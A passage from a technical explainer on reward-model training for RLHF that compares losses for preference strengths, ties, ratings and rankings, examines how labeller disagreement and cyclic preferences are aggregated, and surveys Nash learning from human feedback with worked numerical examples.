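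If people can reliably compare responses to different prompts, the labels would also give scores for those prompts a common zero, which a team needs when it filters responses by a fixed cutoff. A small trial could have the same labellers judge pairs from the same prompt and pairs from different prompts, then judge both kinds again later. Agreement between the two rounds would show whether the wider gaps between responses to different prompts make the judgements more consistent. Asking labellers to explain a few choices in writing would help show whether they were comparing the responses or the prompts.

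## Training on strength, ties, ratings and rankings

The standard objective and most corrections to it use only which response in each pair the labeller chose. If an interface also collects preference strengths, ties, ratings or rankings, the team needs a loss that can use them. Each of these losses adds an assumption about what the labeller meant.

### Strength inside or outside the sigmoid

Let m be the strength label: 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". One way to use it is to subtract it from the score gap:

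−log σ(gap − m).

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues credit this *inside margin* to Meta's work on Llama 2 in 2023. They introduce an alternative, the *outside weight*, which multiplies the loss:

−m log σ(gap).

The table shows both for a pair labelled "much better". The numbers in brackets are the push, which is how strongly training widens the gap.

| Loss | Gap −3 | Gap 1 | Gap 4 |
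|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.05 (0.95) | 0.31 (0.27) | 0.02 (0.02) |
| Inside margin | 6.00 (1.00) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.31 (0.27) |
| Outside weight | 9.15 (2.86) | 0.94 (0.81) | 0.05 (0.05) |

When the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses is 1, the two strength losses have gradients of about the same size. At a gap of 4, the model already gives the chosen response a 98% chance of winning, and the outside weight's gradient is close to zero, while the inside margin's is five times as large. At a gap of −3, where the model has the pair badly wrong, the outside weight's gradient is nearly three times the inside margin's.

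With a single label, both losses keep falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so neither gives the pair a finite best gap. The margin isn't a target for the gap, because the gradient of the margin loss still has magnitude 0.5 when the gap reaches 3.

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are also a design choice. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes an open preference model, INF-ORM, that used 1, 3 and 10. When the numbers are used as an outside weight, only their ratios matter much, since doubling them all has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. An inside margin is in the same units as the scores, so a margin of 3 corresponds to odds of 20 to 1 and a margin of 10 to 22,000 to 1.

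The two losses can also fit different gaps to the same labels. Suppose six labellers call A slightly better and two call B much better. The plain loss ignores strength, so it weighs the labels six to two and fits a gap of 1.10 in A's favour. The outside weight gives each side a total weight of six and fits a gap of zero. The inside margin fits a gap of 1.71 in A's favour, even larger than under the plain loss, because every label adds a margin and more of the labels favour A.

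The outside weight therefore lets a few strong objections cancel many mild preferences. A developer may want that, but σ(gap) then no longer predicts how often labellers choose A. Wang and colleagues justify the weight by arguing that labellers make more mistakes on slight preferences, so those labels should count for less. The small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is consistent with this, since people repeated more of their "much better" choices than their "slightly better" ones.

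### Regression on ratings

If labellers rated each response separately, the model can learn to predict the rating. The loss for each response is

(score − rating)²,

and the best score is the average rating. This gives every prompt the same zero and the same unit, so a team can filter responses with a fixed cutoff. The pairwise losses don't allow that. Wang and colleagues' best pairwise model gave the responses in RewardBench scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was about equally likely to be the better or the worse one of its pair. Regression also gives a response a finite best score after a single rating.

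However, the loss assumes that the step from 0 to 1 on the rating scale is as large as the step from 3 to 4, and that all labellers use the scale in the same way. It also treats a response that everyone rates 2 the same as one that half the labellers rate 0 and the other half rate 4.

When a team switches from a pairwise loss to regression, the reward gaps are in units of the rating scale instead of log-odds, so the team has to retune the KL penalty coefficient β. With β at 0.5, a one-point gap multiplies the policy's odds of the better response by 7.4. If the team had labelled the same scale from 0 to 8 instead of 0 to 4, that gap would be two points and the multiplier would be 55.

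### The matched comparison in HelpSteer2-Preference

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared these losses on one set of prompts and responses that had both ratings and preferences. They trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, where the overall score is the average of four category scores.

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
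| Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Inside margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Outside weight | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain, after regression | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Inside margin, after regression | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
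| Outside weight, after regression | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The last three models started from the helpfulness regression model, and only the one trained with the outside weight improved on it. Wang and colleagues then raised the score to 94.1 by extrapolation, which means moving the model's parameters further in the direction that the second stage of training had moved them.

They conclude that regression and pairwise training work about equally well if the pairwise loss uses the strength labels, and that combining the two works better than either alone. Two further tests support combining them. When they replaced the collected preferences with preferences derived from the ratings, the second stage no longer helped (92.9), so the comparisons seem to contain information that the ratings don't. Reversing the order, with regression second, gave only 92.2. They suggest this is because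 the pairwise model's scores started far outside the rating scale.

The differences are small, though, and come from one dataset and one base model. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so at 92% accuracy the choice of tasks alone gives each overall score a standard error of about half a point. The researchers also tried three learning rates for each loss, tested up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench, and reported the best result. After learning that 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts overlapped with RewardBench, they removed those prompts and retrained the best model, and its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. This drop could be due to contamination or chance, but it is as large as several of the differences in the table.

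The overall score also hides a trade-off. The plain loss scored highest in the table on Reasoning and lowest on Safety, so a team that mainly needs a preference model for code might prefer it.

In their reinforcement learning experiments, Wang and colleagues compared their best preference model only with an earlier regression model built on a different base model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. They also adapted the three pairwise losses to direct preference optimization, but the results gave no reason to prefer one of the three. The plain, inside-margin and outside-weight versions scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9.

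### What later work found about margins

Meta removed the margin term inside the sigmoid when it trained Llama 3 in 2024, reporting that the term helped less as the dataset grew. That is plausible, because with enough comparisons a reward model can learn from the choices alone which pairs of responses differ widely in quality.

Xie and colleagues included both strength losses among the baselines for NormBT, their method of evening out updates. They used the difference between two responses' ratings as m and trained on 80,000 pairs. The inside margin lowered average RewardBench accuracy by about a point with both of their base models. The outside weight raised it by 0.3 points with Gemma and lowered it by 0.4 with Llama. Adding either one to NormBT made it slightly worse. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to noisy ratings.

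These differences are also small, and Xie and colleagues didn't include the margin losses when they repeated their main comparison with five random seeds.

The outside weight did better in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, which calls it "BT with margin" although the formula puts the weight, m, outside the sigmoid. Six experts labelled role-play responses good, normal or bad. The researchers set m to 1 for pairs with the same label, 3 for labels one level apart and 10 for good against bad. The weight raised the overall score on their role-play test from 63.5 to 64.2, and from 66.3 to 67.9 when the training data also included general conversations.

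In the two published comparisons covered here, the inside margin beat the plain loss overall only once, by 0.3 points, when both followed regression. The outside weight has a better record, and its one clear failure came with strengths that the researchers calculated from ratings. It takes little effort to try if labellers gave the strengths themselves.

### A loss for ties

The statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967. Suppose the labeller perceives a difference in value between A and B, equal to the score gap plus some random error. She picks A if the perceived difference is above log θ, picks B if it is below −log θ, and calls a tie if it is in between. The tie parameter θ is at least 1, and a larger θ means more ties. With the same errors as in the standard choice model, this gives

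P(A) = σ(gap − log θ), P(B) = σ(−gap − log θ), P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A) × P(B).

The loss is the negative log probability of the answer the labeller gave. When θ = 1, ties have zero probability and the loss is the standard objective.

| Tie parameter | Score gap | A preferred | B preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1.39 | 73% | 14% | 13% |
| 5 | 0 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
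| 5 | 1.39 | 44% | 5% | 51% |

A recorded tie pushes the two scores together with a force of P(A) − P(B), which is 0.58 in the second row and falls to zero when the scores are equal. Training can fit θ along with the scores if the data include ties. But using a single θ assumes that all labellers need the same perceived difference before choosing, and their tie rates vary a lot.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyse the case where labellers follow this model but the interface has no tie button. They assume that a labeller who would have called a tie picks either response with equal probability. The standard objective then underestimates the reward gap by up to log((1 + θ²)/2θ). With a true gap of 1.39, the fitted gap is 1.34 if θ is 1.5 and 0.84 if θ is 5. The bias is therefore minor unless ties are very common.

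The argument above depends on the assumption that labellers without a tie button toss a coin when they see little difference. If a labeller follows her slight preference instead, she picks A whenever the perceived difference is above zero. Her choices then follow σ(gap) exactly, and the standard objective recovers the true gap. Wang and colleagues hoped for this when they left out the tie button to make labellers look harder. If labellers choose by position or length, neither the coin-toss account nor the slight-preference account is right.

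Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for datasets without ties. At each step, it estimates the bias and subtracts it from the model's current gap before computing the loss. For a positive gap the bias is negative, so subtracting it widens the gap used in the loss, and the model can match the labels with scores that are closer together. With a θ of 5 and a true gap of 1.39, training would settle on a gap of about 0.48, which is further from the truth than the 0.84 reached without the correction. The method raised the accuracy of a very small model (160 million parameters) from 53.3% to 60.4%, but accuracy measures only whether the responses are in the right order, so the gain isn't evidence that the gaps became more accurate.

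To test the tie loss itself, Liu and colleagues used language models to mark ties in Bai and colleagues' dataset. Llama 3 marked 847 of more than 160,000 pairs and Qwen2 marked 3,553, so the two models had very different thresholds. Liu and colleagues trained policies directly on the comparisons, with and without the tie loss, and increased the share of tied pairs in the training data. Policies trained with the tie loss won more often as the share rose, and did best when every pair was a tie.

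That last result is weaker than it looks. Direct preference optimization scores a response by how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, so all scores start at zero. A tie between equal scores gives no gradient, so a policy trained only on ties doesn't change. The comparison was probably between the unchanged starting model and one trained on forced choices between near-equal responses. The second model's worse performance is a good reason not to train on forced guesses, but dropping the ties would have avoided that problem too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human-labelled ties to test on.

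### Thresholds for strength labels

The threshold idea extends to strength labels and explains what the inside margin assumes. Suppose a labeller says "slightly better" when the perceived difference is between 1 and 2, "better" between 2 and 3, and "much better" above 3. The probability of "A is much better" is then σ(gap − 3), which is exactly what the inside margin uses. But the probability of "A is slightly better" is

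σ(gap − 1) − σ(gap − 2),

while the inside margin uses only the first term. It reads "slightly better" as "at least slightly better", so it never treats a weak label as evidence against a wide gap.

The full threshold loss for a single "slightly better" label is lowest at a gap of 1.5 and rises as the gap widens beyond that. Only "much better" pushes the gap towards infinity. As with ties, training could learn the thresholds instead of using preset values. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested this loss, so its advantage is theoretical. It would be worth including in a comparison of strength losses, especially for a team that uses the size of the gaps and not just the order of the responses.

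### A loss for rankings

The simplest way to use a ranking is to split it into pairs and apply the standard objective to each. Ouyang and colleagues did this with rankings of four to nine responses. They averaged the loss over all pairs from a prompt, so a ranking of nine didn't count six times as much as a ranking of four. They also kept those pairs in one batch, because the model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into the dataset separately.

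The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a single observation. It assumes that the labeller picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the responses that remain. For three responses ranked A, B, C, the loss is

−log[e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c)] − log[e^b / (e^b + e^c)].

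Under Plackett-Luce, if responses A, B and C have scores of 1, 0 and −1, the labeller picks A first 67% of the time and then prefers B to C 73% of the time. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of 49% and a loss of 0.72, compared with a total loss of 0.75 for the three separate pairs. With only two responses, Plackett-Luce is the same as Bradley-Terry.

The two methods differ more for long rankings. If nine responses all have the same score, the Plackett-Luce loss is 12.8, while the total loss over the 36 pairs is 25.0, because splitting the ranking into pairs counts much of the same information twice.

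The model also works for interfaces where a user picks a favourite from four responses. The loss is then only the first term, with all four responses in the sum.

Plackett-Luce depends on Luce's choice axiom, so near-duplicates distort its probabilities, as in the red and blue bus example. With three almost identical good answers and one different answer of equal quality, it gives the different one a 25% chance of coming first, when labellers might choose it closer to half the time. The loss also treats the choices for seventh and eighth place as being as reliable as the choice for first. Labellers who have stopped reading closely by then add noise, which pushes the model to score the lowest responses close together. A team can reduce this problem by using only the first few picks, or check for it by asking labellers to rank some sets again.

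### A distribution over quality levels

Models trained with any of these losses give each response a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a preference model that instead gives each response a probability for every quality level from 1 to 9. The model reads the prompt, the response and a set of scoring criteria, followed by the word "Score:". The researchers take the probabilities it assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token and rescale them to add up to one, so the model needs no separate head.

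For a pair, imagine drawing one level for each response. The probability that the chosen response wins is

Σ p(chosen = i) × P(rejected < i), summed over i from 1 to 9,

and the loss is minus its logarithm. If the chosen response has even odds of being a 5 or a 7, and the rejected one of being a 4 or a 6, the chosen response wins 75% of the time and the loss is 0.29. When best-of-n or reinforcement learning needs a single number, the model reports the average level, which is 6 for the chosen response here and 5 for the other. Using the most likely level instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because it produced so many ties.

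Bradley-Terry is a special case of the continuous version of this model. If the difference between the two quality scores follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, centred on the score gap, the chosen response wins with probability σ(gap). The nine-level version does not assume this shape, so the distribution of a response's quality score can have peaks at both 2 and 8.

The researchers say this lets the model represent disagreement among labellers. It can, but comparisons alone may not teach it which response they disagree about. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer A to B. The model fits perfectly if A is divisive, scoring 9 with 80% probability and 1 otherwise, while B always scores 5. It fits just as well if B is divisive, scoring 1 with 80% probability and 9 otherwise, while A always scores 5. If each pair has only one label, the loss is lowest when the model gives the winner a 9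 and the loser a 1 with certainty. The paper's gradient analysis shows that training pushes the model in that direction.

The researchers tie the levels to actual quality by labelling each response good, normal or bad and training the model to score good responses from 7 to 9, normal ones from 4 to 6 and bad ones from 1 to 3. Their method, *region flooding tuning*, also keeps some incentive to raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's within those ranges.

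The paper trained Qwen2.5 models on 130,000 pairs and averaged the results over four benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 74.2 without the quality labels. The paper's headline gain of 2.9 to 7.4 points compares this score with those of public models that used different base models and training data. In a fairer test that changed only the loss, training the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered its scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

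Adding the quality labels raised accuracy on tasks with checkable answers from 66.1% to 67.3%, but lowered the RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. GPT-4o had rated the responses in this general data, and people had corrected only some of the labels, mostly in mathematics and code. The researchers think this introduced noise in other areas. Expert labels worked better. The table gives the overall score on the role-play test, using a 7-billion-parameter model.

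| Loss | Uses quality labels? | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | No | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Outside weight | Yes | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal | No | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal with region flooding | Yes | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The ordinal loss without quality labels did about as well as the outside weight with them, and region flooding made the best use of the labels. The levels also became easier to interpret. The 32-billion-parameter model with region flooding put most of the 100 responses that experts considered good at 7 to 9, and most of the 100 they considered bad at 1 to 3. A team that filters responses with a fixed cutoff could use such a scale directly. The results don't include a policy trained on these scores. A scale that stops at 9 also leaves little room to distinguish between very good responses once the policy produces mostly those.

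## Handling disagreement and cyclic preferences

Labellers who each understand the question and answer it consistently can still disagree with one another. A preference model that gives each response a single score has to resolve that disagreement, and the standard objective does so by a rule that isn't obvious from its formula.

Suppose 55% of labellers rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them in the order B, C, A. The labellers compare all three pairs equally often.

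| Pair | Labellers' choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |

Most labellers prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But the fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C, so best-of-n would pick B. Reinforcement learning with β at 0.5 would multiply the policy's odds of B over A by 2.9. More labels wouldn't change this, because these scores are already the closest fit to the labellers' choices.

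### The voting rule inside the loss

As in the wine stain example, training matches each response's predicted average win rate to its observed one, and a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average. The scores therefore rank B first, with an average win rate of 72.5% (45% against A and 100% against C), followed by A with 55% and C with 22.5%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model ranks responses by their average win rate if the team draws pairs at random, has unlimited data and lets the model give each response any score. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

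The result also applies when labels differ for reasons other than taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the preference model, including the labeller's identity and the instructions she was following. A dataset that mixes helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels therefore has the same problem as one that mixes labels from two groups of people.

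### For and against averaging

Choosing B is often sensible. If each labeller's favourite is worth 1 to her and her last choice 0, B has a higher average value than A unless A's supporters value B at less than 0.18. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring compromises that no group strongly objects to. Critics reply that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

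Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the scores rank responses by their average value across labellers if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response's value.

That condition fails when a minority cares much more than the majority. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from users who mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Say 80% of users lose one unit of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 units per user on average, but responses that mention it lose 80% of comparisons, so the preference model learns to score them lower.

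With only two options, a majority vote would make the same mistake, because a click doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it. Regression on ratings would recover the average value if everyone used the scale the same way, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving extreme preferences their full weight can also be dangerous.

Borda averages also depend on which other responses the team shows. If labellers had compared only A and B, A would have scored 0.20 higher. Adding C reverses the order, even though every labeller thinks C is worse than B. A would also score highest if the team compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs.

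Near-copies have a similar effect, and language models produce many of them. Suppose the team adds eight paraphrases of A, and labellers split evenly between any two versions of it. Each version of A then wins 51% of its comparisons on average and B wins 50.5%, so A moves ahead of B even though no labeller's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the team has to decide how to measure closeness.

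Labellers who know the rule can also exploit it. If A's supporters falsely say they prefer C to B, B's average falls. A wins once just over 35% of all labellers (about two-thirds of A's supporters) do this.

### When the model overrules everyone

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test preference models against two standards from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response scores higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority's choices on every pair form a consistent ranking, and the model can represent that ranking, the scores follow it.

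The example above violates the second standard because the majority ranking is A, B, C, but the scores rank B first. It meets the first standard because everyone prefers B to C, and B scores higher than C. The usual objective always meets the first standard when scores can be set freely. But Ge and colleagues prove that a linear preference model, which learns only a weight for each of a fixed set of features, can violate both standards.

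The proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. In a version with round numbers, the only features are detail and clarity, and the three original responses have (detail, clarity) values of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Sixty percent of labellers like detail and like clarity twice as much, so they rank the responses in that order. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about clarity, so they rank them in reverse. The middle response wins exactly half its comparisons, so its score is halfway between the other two. Detail alone can produce these evenly spaced scores, and the fitted weights are about 0.27 for detail and 0 for clarity.

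The near-copy of the third response is slightly less detailed than the original and clearer by the same amount. Both groups prefer it, the first because it is clearer and the second because it is less detailed. The model scores it lower because detail is the only feature with any weight. Labels comparing the two can't correct this, because the responses are so similar that which one the model scores higher hardly affects the loss.

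Ge and colleagues show that a linear reward model trained with any of a broad family of losses can contradict a unanimous preference, even when every labeller ranks every response. Halpern and colleagues report that later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extends this result beyond linear models. Neither result establishes how often large preference models contradict unanimous preferences in practice, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical.

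They also propose a rule that meets both standards. It starts from each response's *Copeland score*, the number of rivals it beats by majority vote. In the first example, the scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The rule then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the highest Copeland score that some set of feature weights could put there. It never reverses a unanimous preference. The rule requires the majority preference on every pair, which a dataset with one label per pair doesn't contain.

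Teams with several labels per pair sometimes take a majority vote before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the standard objective into Copeland's rule, at least when training can set every score freely, so A would win. The vote also gives a 55% majority the same weight as a unanimous one. For linear models, Ge and colleagues prove that any rule using only the direction of each majority will sometimes violate Pareto optimality. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the trade-offs of enforcing these standards.

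### Why single comparisons hide groups

If each labeller judges only one pair, a team cannot in general find groups of labellers with different preferences and treat them separately, because very different populations can produce the same share of votes for each response.

| Population | Every pair | Choices when picking the best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A | 50 to 50 | A 50%, C 50% |
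| Half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B | 50 to 50 | B 50%, C 50% |
| Everyone guesses | 50 to 50 | A, B and C 33% each |

In the first population, B is everyone's second choice. In the second, A is everyone's second choice, and in the third, nobody has a preference. All three populations produce the same pairwise labels. Asking labellers to pick their favourite of the three responses distinguishes the populations, and asking for a full ranking would record even more about each one.

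Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say that rankings of three or more responses are necessary to identify labeller groups, which seems too strong. In the first population, anyone who picks A over B also picks B over C, while in the second they pick C over B. Two comparisons from the same person are enough to separate these two populations. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per labeller, or one pick from three, can identify the mix of preferences under certain assumptions about its structure. A team that collects pairs should at least record an anonymous labeller number with each label, because otherwise it can't link one person's answers.

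### Giving each response a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets a preference model represent disagreement without identifying groups. The network gives each response a distribution of possible values. In the simpler version this is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the loss when a labeller prefers A to B is

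−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the normal cumulative curve. In the other version, the network gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced values, much like the nine quality levels in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*.

In the A, B, C example, the bell curve version can match all three shares to within about a percentage point. One solution gives A a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 10, and gives B and C means of 0 and −0.1 with almost no spread. A's spread is wide because labellers rank it either first or last. The team can then choose by mean, which favours A, or more cautiously by a low percentile, which favours B.

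Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They measured how often each preference model scored a harmful answer above a safe one when the prompt was a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The cautious score is the 1st percentile of the distribution.

| Preference model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
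|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate values, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Separate values, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution didn't help by itself. Both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did until the researchers switched to the cautious score. With that score, the better of the two cut the rate roughly in half, but its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower than the standard model's. The researchers didn't train a policy on these scores, so the table shows only how the preference models rank ready-made answers.

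The distributions also show how much of the variation in value the prompt and response explain, which is a rough measure of hidden context. For the bell curve version, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. A low share is a reason to look at the data, but it doesn't prove that people disagree, because careless labelling would lower it too.

### Giving each group its own score

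A team with several labels per person can model the groups directly. If group g makes up a share w_g of labellers and gives A and B the scores a_g and b_g, then

P(A beats B) = Σ w_g σ(a_g − b_g), summed over the groups.

A common method for fitting this model starts with rough guesses for each group's scores. It then estimates the probability that each labeller belongs to each group, refits each group's scores with labellers weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the results converge. In the A, B, C example, one choice between A and B is enough to assign a labeller to a group, but a choice between B and C doesn't help because everyone agrees on it. Labellers can therefore be assigned to groups only if the data includes pairs the groups disagree on.

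Halpern and colleagues describe several approaches to disagreement among labellers. Some teams group labellers by demographics, others by their answers. Another method fits a small set of preference models, without grouping labellers, so that the models' combined choices match the overall shares of labellers' choices. Personalised models use a handful of each user's choices to estimate that user's own mix of a few shared scoring functions. The survey reports no measured gains for any of these approaches, and it cites concerns that personalisation could narrow what people see and reinforce their existing views.

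Even with separate scores for each group, the designer still has to decide how to weigh the groups when everyone gets the same response. Averaging the scores gives more influence to groups that answer more consistently, because their score gaps are wider. Separate scores work best when the product can use more than one policy, for example by letting users choose or by showing several answers.

### How often preferences form cycles

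The A, B, C example has a clear majority ranking, but sometimes there isn't one. If a third of labellers rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each labeller is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The standard objective gives all three responses the same score, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either response being preferred in every pair.

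*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) cites psychological research from 1969 and 2018 as evidence that individuals' judgements can be intransitive too. It doesn't report how often this happens in people, and it applies its method to records of which animals dominate which. Good measurements of how often people's judgements of chatbot responses are intransitive are scarce, so Lambert's claim about the utility axioms is hard to assess.

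Counting cycles in raw labels overstates how often preferences are cyclic. A labeller who guesses on all three pairs of responses A, B and C produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Even if labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with true odds of 4 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, one label per pair produces a cycle 7.5% of the time. A cycle is real if it remains after many labels per pair.

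Cycles in a group's majority preferences are probably uncommon. Even if all six rankings of three responses were equally likely, a large group of labellers would have a cycle on only about 9% of triples, and shared tastes should lower that figure.

A poor Bradley-Terry fit isn't evidence of a cycle either. Okahara and colleagues' method splits the log-odds for each pair into a part that fits a ranking and a part that runs around a loop. For three responses, the loop part is one-third of the sum of the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. In the wine stain example, where labellers preferred A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% and A to C 70%, the loop part is 0.64 for each pair, nearly as large as the 0.69 in the three-group cycle above. The wine stain responses still have a clear majority order, because the ranking part is larger than the loop part on every pair.

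### Scoring pairs directly

A network can represent cyclic preferences if it predicts the result of each pair directly. The simplest design reads both responses together and outputs the probability that the first wins. However, a response's predicted chance of winning can change when the two swap places, and comparing 64 responses takes 2,016 forward passes, one for each pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to fix both problems in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*.

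Their general preference model reads each response once and gives it a short list of numbers. With two numbers per response, the log-odds of A over B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the order of presentation makes no difference. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the ordinary score gap. If the three responses are arrows of length 0.89 spaced 120 degrees apart, the log-odds around the loop are all 0.69, which matches the three-group cycle. Two numbers per response can fit any preferences among three responses, and longer lists can fit any set of pairwise preferences. The model also learns from the prompt how much weight to give each pair of numbers.

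Zhang and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on test data with cyclic preferences, where a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. The test data contained cycles by design, so the result confirms that their model can represent cycles but doesn't show that teams need this ability. They also report consistently higher accuracy on RewardBench and improvements on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training policies. RewardBench's pairs are separate and can't form a cycle, so something other than the ability to represent cycles must explain the gain there.

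A team with accurate pairwise predictions still has to decide how to use them. If it needs one number per response, it could average each response's predicted win rate against the other sampled responses, but this is the Borda count again, so B would still win in the A, B, C example.

### A policy that no other policy beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the score with a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and the one whose response labellers are more likely to prefer has the advantage. The method looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy. When both players use such a policy, they are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

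In the A, B, C example, the solution is to always answer A, which beats each of the others 55% of the time. Any policy that sometimes gives another answer would lose to it. In the three-group cycle, no single answer works, because always answering A loses two-thirds of the time to a policy that always answers C. The solution is to give each answer a third of the time, so that any opponent wins exactly half its comparisons.

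Uneven cycles have less intuitive solutions. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. The Nash policy outputs C two-thirds of the time, and A and B one-sixth each. A has the highest average win rate (65%, against 50% for C), but C gets the largest share because it beats A, which would otherwise dominate.

The Nash policy can also change abruptly. In the A, B, C example, it always answers A as long as A's supporters are in the majority, however slim, and always answers B once they aren't. The 45% who rank A last have no effect on the policy. Nash learning mixes answers when majority preferences are cyclic, so it isn't a general way to represent minorities.

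In practice, the method adds a KL penalty for both players and approaches the solution in steps. At each step, it blends the current policy with the starting model to form an opponent, then raises the probability of responses that beat this opponent. The policy's distance from the solution provably shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) has the policy play against its current self and keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Switching each time to whatever beats the current policy would be unstable, since in a cycle C replaces A, B replaces C and A replaces B.

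Nash methods need more comparisons. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) avoids retraining the policy by sampling several responses and solving the game among them. This requires comparing every pair, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. For 16 responses, it needs 120 comparisons, while best-of-n needs 16 scores.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give two reasons to expect only modest gains from Nash learning. First, they prove that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, all objectives that directly maximise a policy's win rate, including ordinary RLHF, have the same best solution. Nash learning can therefore improve on RLHF's target only where preferences don't follow that formula. Second, they found that methods using these objectives did worse in practice than they should in theory because they are hard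 to optimise, and that optimisation success predicted results better than the choice of objective. They recommend training with several random seeds.

### The worst case

Nash learning has a much better theoretical guarantee. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average value across users divided by the average value the method achieves, for the population on which it does worst. With a distortion of 2, users could get as little as half the average value that was achievable.

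The results in the table assume that every response is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that a user picks A over B with probability σ(η × (value of A − value of B)), where a larger η means people more reliably choose the response they value more. The results are for large η and unlimited comparisons.

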